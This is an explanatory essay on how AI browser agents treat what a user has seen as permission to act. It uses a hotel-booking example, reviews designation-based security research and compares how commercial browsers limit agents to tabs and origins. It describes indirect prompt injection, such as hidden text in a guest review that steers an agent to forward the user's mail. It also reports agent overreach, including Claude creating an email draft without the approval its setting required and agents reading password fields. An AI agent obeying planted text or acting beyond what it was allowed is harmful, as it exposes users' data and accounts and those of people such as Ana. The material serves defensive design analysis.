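# What the User Has Seen as Permission for an AI Agent to Act

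## How showing something to a user comes to count as permission

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks for a person by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, similarly defines them as language models combined with other software so that they can call and run external tools. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, because an agent that misreads a room rate may already have paid for the room. A browser agent reads and operates web pages, often inside the user's own browser. The user is already logged in there to a mailbox, a bank and a few shops, so the agent can do much of what the user could do by hand.

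Authorization is the decision about which of these actions may go ahead, and a system makes it whether or not a person has agreed to anything. Michael and Roesner found an example when they tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT handled permission differently in two modes, although the user's wishes had not changed. Its chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action that a permission setting covered. In agent mode, where ChatGPT drives a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and it opened Gmail freely.

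Systems that neither ask the user about every action nor allow every action need another basis for acting. A common one is the visible context, which is whatever was on the user's screen or in the conversation when the user made the request. For example, a page was open on the screen, a link appeared in the chat, or the user read a summary and pressed a button. Each of these can be evidence that the user agreed, but some are much stronger evidence than others.

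### One request, two tabs

Suppose a user has a hotel's booking page open in one tab and webmail in another, and tells a browser agent, "book the hotel in this tab and send Ana the confirmation". The page offers a double room for two nights at two rates, and only the more expensive one is refundable. This is an ordinary kind of request. *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for users from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists purchases and bookings among the tasks that agents complete in a user's name.

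"This tab" refers to the hotel page, which gives the agent some grounds to read the page and fill in the form. The user did not mention the webmail tab, though the agent can hardly email Ana without it.

After the booking, the hotel emails a confirmation that contains a link to a voucher. A system might let the agent open the link because it is now on the user's screen. If the user had typed the address into the chat, the reason for permission would be that the user had supplied the address, not just received it.

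Before paying, the agent may also show a preview, which is a description of a pending action. For a hotel booking, it might list the hotel, the dates, the non-refundable rate, the €240 total and the card the agent will charge. The user then presses "Confirm". An approval prompt is any request that the user allow or refuse a pending action, and it can contain much less detail, as in "Allow the agent to continue?"

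The browser treats the two tabs as different origins. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address (for the hotel, https, its domain name and, usually, port 443). Browsers keep origins separate so that code running on the hotel's page cannot read the user's mail in the next tab. An agent that works in both tabs carries information between them because the task requires it. Chrome's origin sets limit which origins its agent may read or act on, in an attempt to restore part of that separation.

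The crossing is dangerous because of indirect prompt injection, in which text planted in content the agent reads, such as a page or an email, steers it away from the user's task. A language model receives the user's request and the hotel page as the same kind of text and cannot reliably separate instructions from data. A guest review could include a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to the user, that directs agents to forward the newest messages in the mailbox. The hotel request combines untrusted content, private data and the ability to act. According to Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, the AEPD advises against tasks that combine these three and holds that no measure completely removes the risk of prompt injection.

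Restricting the agent to the two sites would stop some of this. *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), draft minutes from W3C, the web's main standards body, records a November session where one participant proposed hard limits on which sites an agent may act on for a given prompt. Another objected that a site within the limits could still use prompt injection to push the agent towards a product at a modestly inflated price. The hotel in the example could do this. Its site would be within the limits because the user pointed at its page, but pointing at the page does not show which room the user wanted.

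### The inferences between display and agreement

Suppose the agent books the non-refundable room because that rate stood on the page when the user spoke. Anyone who wants to say that the user thereby authorized the booking has to accept a chain of claims:

1. The rate appeared on the user's screen. It may instead have sat further down the page, in text the agent could read and the user had not scrolled to.
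2. The user looked at it, and not only at the photographs.
3. The user noticed it, including the word "non-refundable" in small grey type.
4. The user understood it: what the hotel keeps after a cancellation, and whether €240 covers one night or two.
5. The user intended this action. Someone can know perfectly well that a cheap rate exists and want the other one.
6. The situation has not changed since. The price is the same, the room is still free, and the tab still shows the same hotel.

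Software can more or less check the first claim, and it can check much of the last. The claims in between are about what a person sees and thinks, which a system can only guess from behaviour. Studies of attention have found that people look at things without noticing them more often than one might expect.

A chain like this weakens quickly. Take it as certain that the rate was on the screen. The chance that everything else holds is then a product of conditional probabilities:

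P(looked) × P(noticed, given looked) × P(understood, given noticed) × P(intended, given understood) × P(unchanged, given all of these)

If each of the five steps holds 90% of the time, all five hold together about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 90% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and isn't based on data about real users. At 99% per step, all five would hold about 95% of the time, and at 80%, only about 33%. One weak step can lower the result sharply even when the others are reliable. If noticing holds 50% of the time and the other four steps hold 99% of the time, the result is about 48%.

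The multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, since each figure is conditional on the steps before it. If the result is 59%, users may still accept some of the other 41% of bookings. A user who never noticed "non-refundable" may be happy with the cheaper room. The booking is then welcome, but what was on the screen does not justify it, and the same reasoning would have led the agent to make the same booking for a user who needed to be able to cancel.

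Some designs apply the final step, the assumption that nothing has changed, well beyond the original decision. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that update their rules based on the user's choices to allow or deny an action, without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. Such a system assumes that one decision holds in all later circumstances. They saw something similar in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the old permissions, but an earlier session reopened from the app's history still had access to the user's folders, and they found no setting in the app to withdraw it.

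### Why designers use it all the same

The argument for treating visible context as permission is that the user has already acted. Someone who says "this tab" has identified the hotel, so the answer to "May I read this page?" is already clear. Asking anyway uses up attention that the user will need later, when the agent asks about the €240. A participant in the W3C session called confirmation fatigue the biggest single problem with keeping a human in the loop, and the AEPD warns that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control. Another participant observed that users may be frustrated if the agent can't help with something they see on a page because it can't see it.

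Twelve of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed aim to spare users from specifying permissions directly. Five of these use no user-written rules and instead predict from context what the agent may do, typically from the user's request or the state of the agent's work.

Commercial products also infer permission, and not always openly. Claude's chatbot offers the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" and watched it create an email draft without asking. The browser's console showed that the request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the console record is better evidence and shows that the user was not asked. They report that users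 could stop this behaviour only by revoking access to the tool. The best defence of not asking is probably that an unwanted draft does little harm, but it would be much harder to defend sending an email on the same inference.

As a compromise, one suggestion in the W3C minutes was to have the user confirm access at the start of a task instead of at every step. For instance, the user could let the agent read and act in Gmail while it stays logged out of everything else. For the hotel booking, that would mean one question covering two sites. The answer would establish where the agent may work, but the agent would still have to infer which rate to choose.

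### Exposure, designation and confirmation

"The user saw it" can describe quite different events, and arguments about agents go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Exposure means only that something was on the screen. On a hotel page, this includes the small print under the room rate, the voucher link and any advertisement beside the photographs. The user does not have to do anything to be exposed to content, and anyone who can place content on the page can expose them to it, including the hotel, an advertiser or a stranger who leaves a review. If a system treats exposure as authority, an attacker can gain authority just by getting something displayed.

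Designation is the user's deliberate act of singling out one object, for example by picking a file or naming a tab. "This tab" designates the hotel page. It is good evidence that the user looked at the page and knew roughly what it was, but much weaker evidence that the user saw any particular line on it. It also doesn't settle what the agent may do with the page, although the verb in the request often helps. Here the user said "book", not "compare". Access control gadgets build on designation. They are on-screen controls that let a user pick a resource and grant access to it with the same click. "Ana" is also a designation, but a looser one if the address book contains two people of that name.

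When users confirm an action, they say yes to a description of it. Because the description is of the action itself, confirmation can settle what designation leaves open, provided that the description is accurate and includes what matters, and that the user reads it. If a preview gives the hotel and the price but omits the cancellation terms, the user says yes to something other than the booking the agent will make. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) make a related point about oversight in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, the report of a workshop with thirty experts. A supervisor may see only the final output when the events that matter happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask. The yes must also come from the user. A participant at the W3C session pointed out that when a website asks for confirmation, the agent can click "yes" itself.

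Exposure, designation and confirmation can't be ranked by name alone. A user who types out a document's full address has expressed more than one who presses "Continue" under a vague sentence. In the hotel example, the user has designated the page and Ana, and confirms the payment only by accepting a preview. The user has only been exposed to the voucher link.

European law makes a comparable distinction for consent to the processing of personal data. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires a clear affirmative act. Ticking a box or choosing a technical setting can qualify, but silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 32 UK GDPR*. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary of guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of European data protection regulators, rejects scrolling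 or swiping through a page as consent but accepts swiping a bar to agree to a stated use of stated information. The gestures are nearly the same, but only the second responds to a specific request. The rule does not determine whether a hotel booking binds the user, which is a matter for contract law, and consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on a wider reform of these rules in October 2026, but Parliament still had none when Rijo (2026) reported on it in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

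The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity but covers companies that provide the means for it. A person booking a private weekend away is therefore probably exempt, while the agent's provider may well be covered. This matters for Ana, who has not agreed to anything. People who correspond with someone whose agent can read the mailbox are likely to know nothing about the agent, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). Hennis reports that the AEPD advises that a user's authorization does not extend to other people's data. The user can tell the agent to send Ana the booking, but the user's "Confirm" does not settle on her behalf whether the agent may search her old messages for her address.

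## Choosing an object as permission to use it

Long before AI agents, security researchers worked on designs in which a person grants access to something by picking it. Email attachments work this way, since someone who attaches a file doesn't have to separately give the recipient permission to read it. Most of the argument for treating "this tab" as permission comes from this research, which grew out of a problem that browser agents share.

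### The confused deputy

In the 1970s Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this compiler destroyed the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and the developers had given it a licence to write to any file there so that it could record which language features people used in a separate statistics file. The billing file was also in SYSX, and one customer learned its name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

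The customer named the file, but the compiler overwrote it using its own authority. According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and could not indicate which one a given request relied on. Checking file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and SYSX held other sensitive files. The developers added a system call for choosing between the two authorities. This would have blocked the overwrite, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

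Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file could still type its name, but that would not give the compiler permission to use the file.

Similarly, a browser agent gets its authority from the user's logins, while many of the names it works with come from web pages. If the agent follows the hidden line in the guest review, the mail service checks the user's session, finds it valid and forwards the messages. The agent is arguably more vulnerable than the compiler, because the compiler's code kept the customer's file name separate from its own, and a language model has no such reliable separation.

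### Yee's rules and the file picker

Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, distinguishes two ways to keep a program within the limits its user would accept. Security by admonition warns the user or asks for confirmation when the program tries something doubtful. Security by designation starts the program with very little authority and grants more through the same actions the user takes to tell it what to do. Yee prefers designation wherever it is feasible, because a computer cannot determine exactly what a user finds acceptable and therefore cannot determine when to warn. With designation, the user also starts the exchange and so knows what the access is for.

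Before asking the user "Is this action acceptable?", a designer should find out how the action was specified. If it traces back to something the user did on the screen, the designer moves that interaction into software the user trusts and lets the interaction grant the authority, instead of asking the question.

File access is the standard example. In a conventional system, a program shows a dialog box, gets back a file name, and opens the file using its general right to open anything the user can. Yee would remove that right and have the operating system run the dialog box. The program would receive a handle that opens only the chosen file, and the user would notice no difference. Two experimental systems, CapDesk and Polaris, built such trusted file pickers, which their developers called powerboxes. Yee reports that 20 of the 24 people who had tried Polaris found it comfortable enough for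 daily work, which is encouraging, though the group was small.

The powerbox is now in ordinary use. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that macOS runs the open and save panels in a separate process and gives a restricted app access to whatever the user selects. If the user selects a folder, the app also gets access to everything inside it, including nested folders. The app can save a bookmark that lets it access the file again after restarting. So one click can give an app access to thousands of files, and the app can keep that access after the task that required it is finished.

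Yee's article also lists ten rules for secure interaction design, first published two years earlier:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Path of least resistance | The easiest way to do a task is also the safest |
| Appropriate boundaries | The interface separates objects and actions along lines that matter to the user |
| Explicit authorization | Authority passes on only through a user action that people understand as granting it |
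| Visibility | The user can easily check who holds authority |
| Revocability | The user can easily take authority back, where that is possible |
| Expected ability | The interface does not suggest that users have powers they lack |
| Trusted path | Nobody can fake or corrupt the channel between the user and the software that handles authority |
| Identifiability | Identical things look identical and different things look different |
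| Expressiveness | Users can state the policy they want |
| Clarity | The effect of granting authority is apparent before it happens |

Yee judged that CapDesk met all of these except visibility and revocability. Those two matter most when a grant lasts, as with the reopened Claude Cowork session that still had its old folder access. For the hotel request, explicit authorization is probably the hardest rule to meet. The user certainly performed an action by saying "this tab", but it is much less clear whether people understand those words as granting anything, and if so, what.

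Yee acknowledged that designation sometimes fails. Email worms of the period spread because double-clicking opened documents but also launched programs. A user who wanted only to read an attachment ran it instead, because they could choose the file but not what to do with it. Phishing is harder to handle because someone who clicks a link in a forged email hasn't specified an address, so the system can't tell whether they meant to visit paypal.com or paypai.com. Yee relied on warnings here because the user hadn't designated a site.

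### How an access control gadget works

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended the file picker's approach to cameras, location, the clipboard, text messages and data held by other applications. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions at installation and then granted them permanently, while iOS asked the user the first time an app requested a resource. They considered Android's approach too broad and iOS's prompts so disruptive that users learn to ignore them. They proposed inferring permission from the buttons people already press.

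Their access control gadget is a button that appears inside an application but does not belong to it. Taking a photo goes as follows:

1. The application asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to place a "take picture" gadget at a certain position in its window.
2. The camera's resource monitor, a privileged program through which all access to the camera passes, supplies the button.
3. The kernel activates the button once it meets the display rules.
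4. The user clicks. The kernel reports the click to the resource monitor, with an anonymous identifier for the application.
5. The monitor takes one picture, and the kernel delivers it to the application.

The application never controls the camera. If it had even brief access, it could take the picture later, when the camera might be pointing at something else.

The display rules provide display integrity, the guarantee that the user sees the real control, whole and unaltered, before acting on it. First, the kernel isolates the gadget's pixels, so the application around it cannot repaint them. Second, the gadget must be opaque and entirely visible, and it greys out if anything covers part of it. Without this rule, an application could lay a "Copy" label over a "Paste" button. Third, the gadget becomes active only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds,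 so an application can't capture a click by making the gadget appear under the cursor just as the user is about to press. (Similar attacks on current agents are covered under fake and obscured interfaces.) The delay gives someone time to react to a familiar button, but not to read a cancellation policy.

The input rule guarantees input authenticity, meaning that a click or keystroke came from the person and not from software. The kernel passes on only events from physical devices, sends them only to the application in use, and does not let one application generate input for another. It also draws the cursor over a gadget, so the user can't be misled about where the click will land.

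The system still has to establish which application the user meant. An advertisement on a news page could embed a location gadget and copy the page's design to make readers think they were sharing their location with the newspaper. So by default only the outermost application may embed gadgets, though it can pass that right to the applications inside it.

Grants of access last for different lengths of time. A photo needs one-time access, while a video recording needs session access, which the user starts and stops with the record button. In both cases the user's action shows how long the access should last. Scheduled access covers tasks such as a backup every twelve hours, and the user sets the conditions in a gadget. Permanent access isn't tied to what the user is doing at the time, so the design discourages it with extra confirmations and stricter app-store review.

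Roesner and colleagues sort the threats into three classes. In a "when" threat, an application uses a resource at a moment the user did not intend. In a "who" threat, the wrong application uses the resource. In a "what" threat, one application passes another content the user did not choose, either malicious content or the wrong private data. The gadgets address the first two. Roesner and colleagues leave "what" threats out of scope because checking content for malice is a separate research problem and an application that already has data can leak it over the network. They also exclude the case of a user who mistakes a fake Facebook app for the real one. Those limits were reasonable for phone apps in 2012, but prompt injection is a "what" threat.

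### What the evaluation found

To estimate the security benefit, Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox and identified those involving access to user-owned resources. Their design would have eliminated 36 of the 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of the 26 in Firefox (96%). However, it would have stopped only one of the eight bugs in which content that the user transferred from one application attacked another. These figures come from classifying old bugs, not from testing attacks on a working system.

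They also examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of sensitive resources. Of these, 62% needed only one-time or session access in direct response to a user action. Five of the apps needed permanent access, but Android gave it to any app that listed a resource at installation.

The first user study was an online survey of 139 people. More than 40%, the largest group but not a majority, wrongly believed that applications could read the clipboard only when the user pasted. The survey also tested an earlier design that left buttons to the application and protected only the cursor. The cursor displayed a short text saying what the button underneath really did, and some of the buttons had false labels. Of the participants, 61% said they had not noticed the cursor text, and only 44% of the rest reported noticing that it contradicted a button. People mostly followed the button, and 87%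 of the attack trials succeeded. Telling about half the participants about the cursor text beforehand made no significant difference. These results are good evidence for protecting the whole control, and they cast doubt on any design that relies on users to notice a correction in small text.

In the second survey, 186 people saw screenshots of real Android apps and said when an app could use the camera, the location or text messaging, and when it should be able to. On average across these resources, most respondents thought an app could not use a resource before they pressed the relevant button, and more thought it should not be able to. They were less strict about location than about the camera or text messages. In one scenario, an app sent a text after each missed call. Sixty-two per cent wrongly believed it could send texts only after a missed call, and 74% thought this should be the rule.

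Gadgets therefore match what many people already assume about buttons. However, both samples were about 80% male, and the second survey measured opinions about screenshots rather than behavior on a phone. A match with expectations also doesn't show that a user meant a particular click to grant permission. Roesner and colleagues point out that a malicious game could use location gadgets as the circles in tic-tac-toe. The user would click a genuine gadget but think they were playing a game.

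### Versions for systems already in use

The gadgets needed an operating system built for them and applications rewritten to include them. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) tried to get some of the benefit on ordinary Linux without changing any applications. When an application asks for the microphone, for example, the kernel grants the request only if the user clicked or typed in that application less than a preset time earlier. Software-generated clicks do not count, and the system displays an alert that other programs cannot cover.

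This stops a hidden program from recording in the background, because the user never interacts with it. But any click in an application is enough to allow recording, whatever the click was for. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot match an input to a precise intention, which is why it shows the alert. AUDACIOUS, a 2016 system for Android by Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, kept the gadgets but moved them into a trusted software library. Automated analysis of each app's code and checks while the app runs replace the protection that the modified operating system had provided.

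Web browsers use a rule much like Overhaul's, called user activation. According to Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs*, Chrome has kept two bits for each window since version 72. The "sticky" bit records whether the user has ever interacted with the window, and the "transient" bit records whether they have done so in about the last second. Rousso (2022), in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, raised the transient period to five seconds in WebKit, the engine Safari uses, to match other browsers. MDN's *Sticky activation* explains that pressing most keys counts as interaction, but moving the mouse or scrolling does not, because those events aren't necessarily intentional.

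*User Activation v2* describes three levels of strictness. Opening a new window uses up the activation, so one click allows one window. Going full screen requires a recent interaction but does not use it up. Playing video automatically requires only some past interaction. The rule works well against pages that act when no user is present, but the browser cannot use it to determine what the user wanted. Roesner and colleagues had already made this objection to a similar rule in Flash, noting that people often click for reasons unrelated to the access a program gets.

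Chrome's permission elements are closer to the gadgets. A website places the element in its page, and the browser draws the button and restricts its styling. The software company OpenReplay reports that the location button must be fully opaque, with a contrast of at least 3:1 between text and background, and that it stops working if the contrast is too low or the font too small. Google tested a general version from Chrome 126 to 143 and then split it into elements for particular resources. The Chrome 153 notes on Chrome Platform Status list separate camera and microphone elements. In Roesner and colleagues' design, a click granted access by itself. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* for the location element describes a more cautious process, in which the click is followed by a confirmation that the browser controls.

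Google has published some results from sites in the trial. Failures to turn on the camera or microphone fell by 46.9% at Zoom, according to Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions*. Among Cisco users who had first refused access, about 10% later granted it through the old prompts and more than 65% with the new element, according to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element*. Both are large improvements for people trying to join a call. Zoom's figure compares all its desktop Chrome users before and after it introduced the element, so other changes over that time could have contributed. It also counts dismissing the permission prompt as a failure. The trials therefore show that more people granted access. Most people on a video-call site presumably wanted to, but the element could also increase grants on a site where they did not.

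### From a file to a tab

Picking a file works as permission partly because the program's function indicates what the user expects it to do with the file. Someone who opens a letter in a word processor expects it to display the letter and perhaps save changes. An agent has no single function, so the permission depends heavily on the verb in the user's request, such as "book". But the browser cannot enforce that verb the way the kernel enforces "take picture". A language model has to interpret it, and the hotel page can influence the interpretation. Double-clicking an attachment raises the same problem, but an agent can take many more actions.

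It is also unclear how long the permission should last. One-time access to a camera ends when the photo is taken. The hotel task might end when the user pays, when Ana gets her email, or after the stay, if the agent is supposed to watch for changes. Timing rules do not fit well either, because an agent may work for several minutes after the user's last keystroke. A threshold of a few seconds would expire in the middle of the booking, and one long enough to cover the whole task would allow nearly anything the agent did in that time.

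A tab is also a less definite object than a letter. A hotel tab may include a logged-in account with saved cards and past bookings, as well as reviews by strangers. Choosing a tab, like choosing a folder in Apple's file picker, includes everything inside. But a tab is less stable than a folder, because the page can redirect to a payment company's site while the tab stays the same. The next section covers how browsers limit an agent to particular tabs and sites.

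Gadgets also depend on the system identifying the source of each request. The kernel can distinguish the newspaper from the advertisement inside it because it runs them as separate applications. When an agent tries to send an email, the browser cannot determine whether the user or the guest review prompted it. The input rule is also hard to apply, because a browser agent does much of its work by operating buttons. If the browser treats the agent's clicks as the user's, the agent can press a gadget itself; otherwise, the person has to press every gadget.

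Designation could still help agents in cases like Ana's email. Yee proposed a mail handle, which works like a file handle but permits sending to a single address. The program receives the handle when the user picks a name from the system's address book. Had the user given the agent a handle for Ana, the instruction hidden in the review could still fool the model, but the agent would have no means of sending mail to the attacker. The user would have to pick Ana from a list that trusted software displays. If the model instead reads the word "Ana" and looks up the address itself, planted text could affect which recipient it chooses.

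The room rate is more difficult. The user could single out the right object by clicking on the refundable rate before handing over to the agent, but the hotel controls the display, including how the rates are listed and what the buttons do.

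## Open and shared tabs as the limits of an agent's reach

A browser has to turn a request like "book the hotel in this tab" into rules that software can enforce. These rules determine which pages the browser sends to the language model, where the agent may click and type, and when it may move to another site. Browser makers have based many of these rules on which tab the user is viewing and which tabs the user adds to the chat or mentions.

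Tabs are a convenient boundary for an agent's access because people already understand them and the browser tracks which ones are open. But browser security works by origin, and an origin usually includes much more than the page in a tab. If a hotel chain puts forty hotels and its customer accounts on one domain, permission for that origin covers all forty hotels and the user's account settings, though the user may have meant to allow only one page.

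### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google tries to keep an agent from undoing the separation between sites. For the hotel request, the full design, called Agent Origin Sets, would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model, which is the part of Gemini that reads pages and chooses the next action, proposes the origins it needs. These would include the hotel's site and the webmail.
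2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. Chrome keeps untrusted web content away from this function, so the hidden line in the guest review cannot address it directly.
3. Chrome puts each approved origin in one of two sets, which it keeps for the session. The agent can read a read-only origin, such as a travel guide with a map of the area. On a read-writable origin, such as the hotel's, it can also click and type.
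4. Chrome withholds content from all other origins. If the hotel page contains a frame, meaning a separate page displayed inside it, from an unrelated advertising company, the model does not receive the frame.
5. If the planning model wants to visit a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that compares actions with the user's goal, checks the origin's relevance before Chrome adds it and opens the page. The same critic vets a page that moves to a new origin by itself, as when the hotel hands over to a payment company. Chrome also restricts addresses that the model writes itself to known, public ones.

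When the user explicitly shares a page, the planning model can use it as context, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin. For example, if the user shares a webmail tab and a message there recommends another booking site, the agent can read the recommendation but can't visit the site without that approval.

The two sets limit where a hijacked agent can carry data. If it can read *n* origins and write to *m* of them, there are *m*(*n* − 1) routes from one site to another. If the agent can read the hotel, webmail and travel guide sites but write only to the first two, there are four routes. Making the guide writable raises the number to six. However, the count doesn't reflect that webmail can send a message to any address, so once the agent can write to the webmail, an attacker doesn't need a route to any other site.

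According to Parker, the first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate category for sites the agent could read but not act on. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's later account for business customers, describes limiting the agent to origins relevant to the immediate task but does not distinguish reading from acting, so it leaves open whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set. Berschadski also says that Chrome's browsing history now marks pages the agent opened in the background, which at least lets users find out afterwards where it went.

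The agent's reach depends heavily on which sites count as "relevant". Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the decision withstands malicious input. A user who names a tab deliberately chooses one page, but the gating function then makes further choices about sites the user may never have mentioned. A model's judgement that a site would help with the task does not mean the user has permitted the agent to go there.

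### How users include tabs

Chrome shares the current tab with Gemini by default when the user starts a new chat. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that the user can add up to ten recent tabs from any Chrome window, that a glowing underline marks the shared tabs, and that the user can remove a tab or turn off the default. The user designates a tab by picking it from the list. Default sharing is a much weaker sign of permission because, like a pre-ticked box, it shows only that the user did not change the setting.

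Google has also tested broader sharing in Chrome Canary, the browser's experimental version, with a setting that automatically shares relevant open tabs with AI Mode, Google's conversational search. According to Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs*, the setting sends the content and addresses of tabs in the current window, and users can list sites never to share. They must think of the sensitive sites in advance, and someone who lists their bank could easily forget the clinic whose test results are open in another tab.

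Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven other browsers in late January and early February 2026 and found that they set different limits. In Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, and in Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, the user could explicitly include more tabs in a request. Copilot in Microsoft Edge read other open tabs without this step. Comet, Perplexity's browser, combined two tabs from the same origin but not from different ones, so it would not have combined the hotel tab with the webmail. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its AI Mode received page content only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, then displayed the resulting prompt in the chat.

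Firefox's prompt described the text of the page as "selected", although the user had not highlighted anything and had only pressed a button that applied to the whole page. This wording is harmless in a request for a summary, but in a system that gave selected text more authority than other text, it would give the whole page that authority.

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had trouble telling tabs apart even when the user had named them. Its assistant reported that it could see only the active tab. Roesner and Kohlbrenner followed its suggestion to visit each tab in turn, call one "Tab A" and the other "Tab B", and then ask about both. Atlas did not reliably match the labels with the pages, and some of its answers drew on pages they had visited earlier, so an agent can work from the wrong tab even when the user has clearly named the right one.

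An agent may also remember a tab's contents after the user removes the tab. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list facts from several earlier pages on different sites. Atlas and Gemini in Chrome also drew on past chats in new tabs. If the user had once asked for a summary of a fake hotel site with a false telephone number, the agent might give that number weeks later when asked how to reach the real hotel. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a similar attack with a bank's contact details and note that it needs no prompt injection. The agent only has to read the false page once and later forget where the number came from.

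### What the agent reads and the user does not see

To find out which parts of a page each agent had read, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built web pages about a person named Alice and mentioned a different animal in each location. They mentioned cats on the main page, horses in a frame inside it, and koalas in a second tab. On another page, they put one animal in a hidden part of the code and another so far down that the reader had to scroll. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked, so an agent that answered "horses" must have read the frame.

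They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate web pages, making eight configurations in all. The table shows their main results for hidden text and for tabs and frames from a different origin.

| Configuration | Other tab | Embedded frame | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | With user's permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Only through chat memory | No | Yes |
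| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | With user's permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | With user's permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" means the agent read the content at least once. When an agent failed, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried at least three more times in fresh chats, so a "no" is only moderately strong evidence that it could not read the content. A refusal by the model and a technical barrier can also look the same from outside. A cleverer prompt may overcome a refusal, but the model can't reveal text that the browser never sent it.

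All eight configurations read text on the main page that was out of view. People usually want this, since a summary that stopped at the bottom of the screen would be useless. But it means that a user who had the page open did not necessarily see what the agent read. In the hotel booking, the first step from display to agreement is to assume that the user saw that text, and this assumption can fail on any page longer than the screen.

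When a page contained a frame from another site, Gemini and Comet read even the parts of the frame that were scrolled out of view. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read only the visible part, apparently because they worked from an image of the screen. Either of these two could therefore read all of the hotel's page but only the visible half of a booking form embedded in it, and the user would have no sign of where the agent stopped reading.

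Hidden text is worse than off-screen text because the user can't reveal it by scrolling. Atlas and Claude for Chrome both read an element the page did not display. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude also read what the experimenters had typed into a password field, where a person sees only dots. An agent that reads what the user can't see can therefore take in the user's secrets as well as an attacker's instructions.

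A website can also serve different content to different visitors. In the experiment, every agent received the personalized version of a page, so the agents either read the page already loaded in the tab or loaded it again with the user's cookies, the small files that a site uses to recognize a visitor. Loading the page again gives the site a chance to send the agent something different, which is harder to do when the agent reads the loaded page. The user may also never see pages that an agent opens in the background. Agents that openly identify themselves make things easier for honest websites, but also for a dishonest one that wants to prepare a separate version for them.

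The user may also see something that the agent does not. Under Chrome's design, the user sees the whole page, including banner advertisements, while the agent receives only the frames relevant to its task. Leaving out advertisements is sensible because an attacker can buy one, but hotels often use a frame from another company for the booking calendar or payment form. If the gating function leaves out the frame with the cancellation terms, the user may still reasonably assume that the agent has taken them into account. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Copilot about frames, it replied that nothing in the page content suggested there were any. The page did contain frames, but the content Copilot received apparently gave no sign of them.

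#### Narrowing the gap

Browsers can reduce the difference between the two views by filtering what the agent receives. Five of the eight configurations did not read the hidden element, which suggests that filtering is feasible. However, the experiment tested only one way of hiding text. A filter that removes undisplayed elements would miss white letters on a white background and letters too small to read, because both are part of the displayed page. It could also remove legitimate content, such as the cancellation terms that many pages hide until the reader clicks "Show details".

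Giving the agent only screenshots would bring its view closer to the user's. However, it would have to scroll through long pages, which would slow it down, and it might still read faint text that a person would overlook. Even if the two views matched exactly, that would show only that the text was on the screen, not that the user had read it.

Chrome adds a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection and blocks actions based on content it judges to be an attack. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything. It also addresses only content written to manipulate the model. The word "non-refundable" at the bottom of a hotel page is true and legitimate, so the classifier should not flag it, but the agent may act on it without the user's knowledge.

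Origin-based filtering has a similar limit. It can keep out a frame from an advertising company, but the guest review is part of the hotel's own page. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injected instructions can appear. If the agent needs the hotel's origin to make the booking, the filter will let in the review too.

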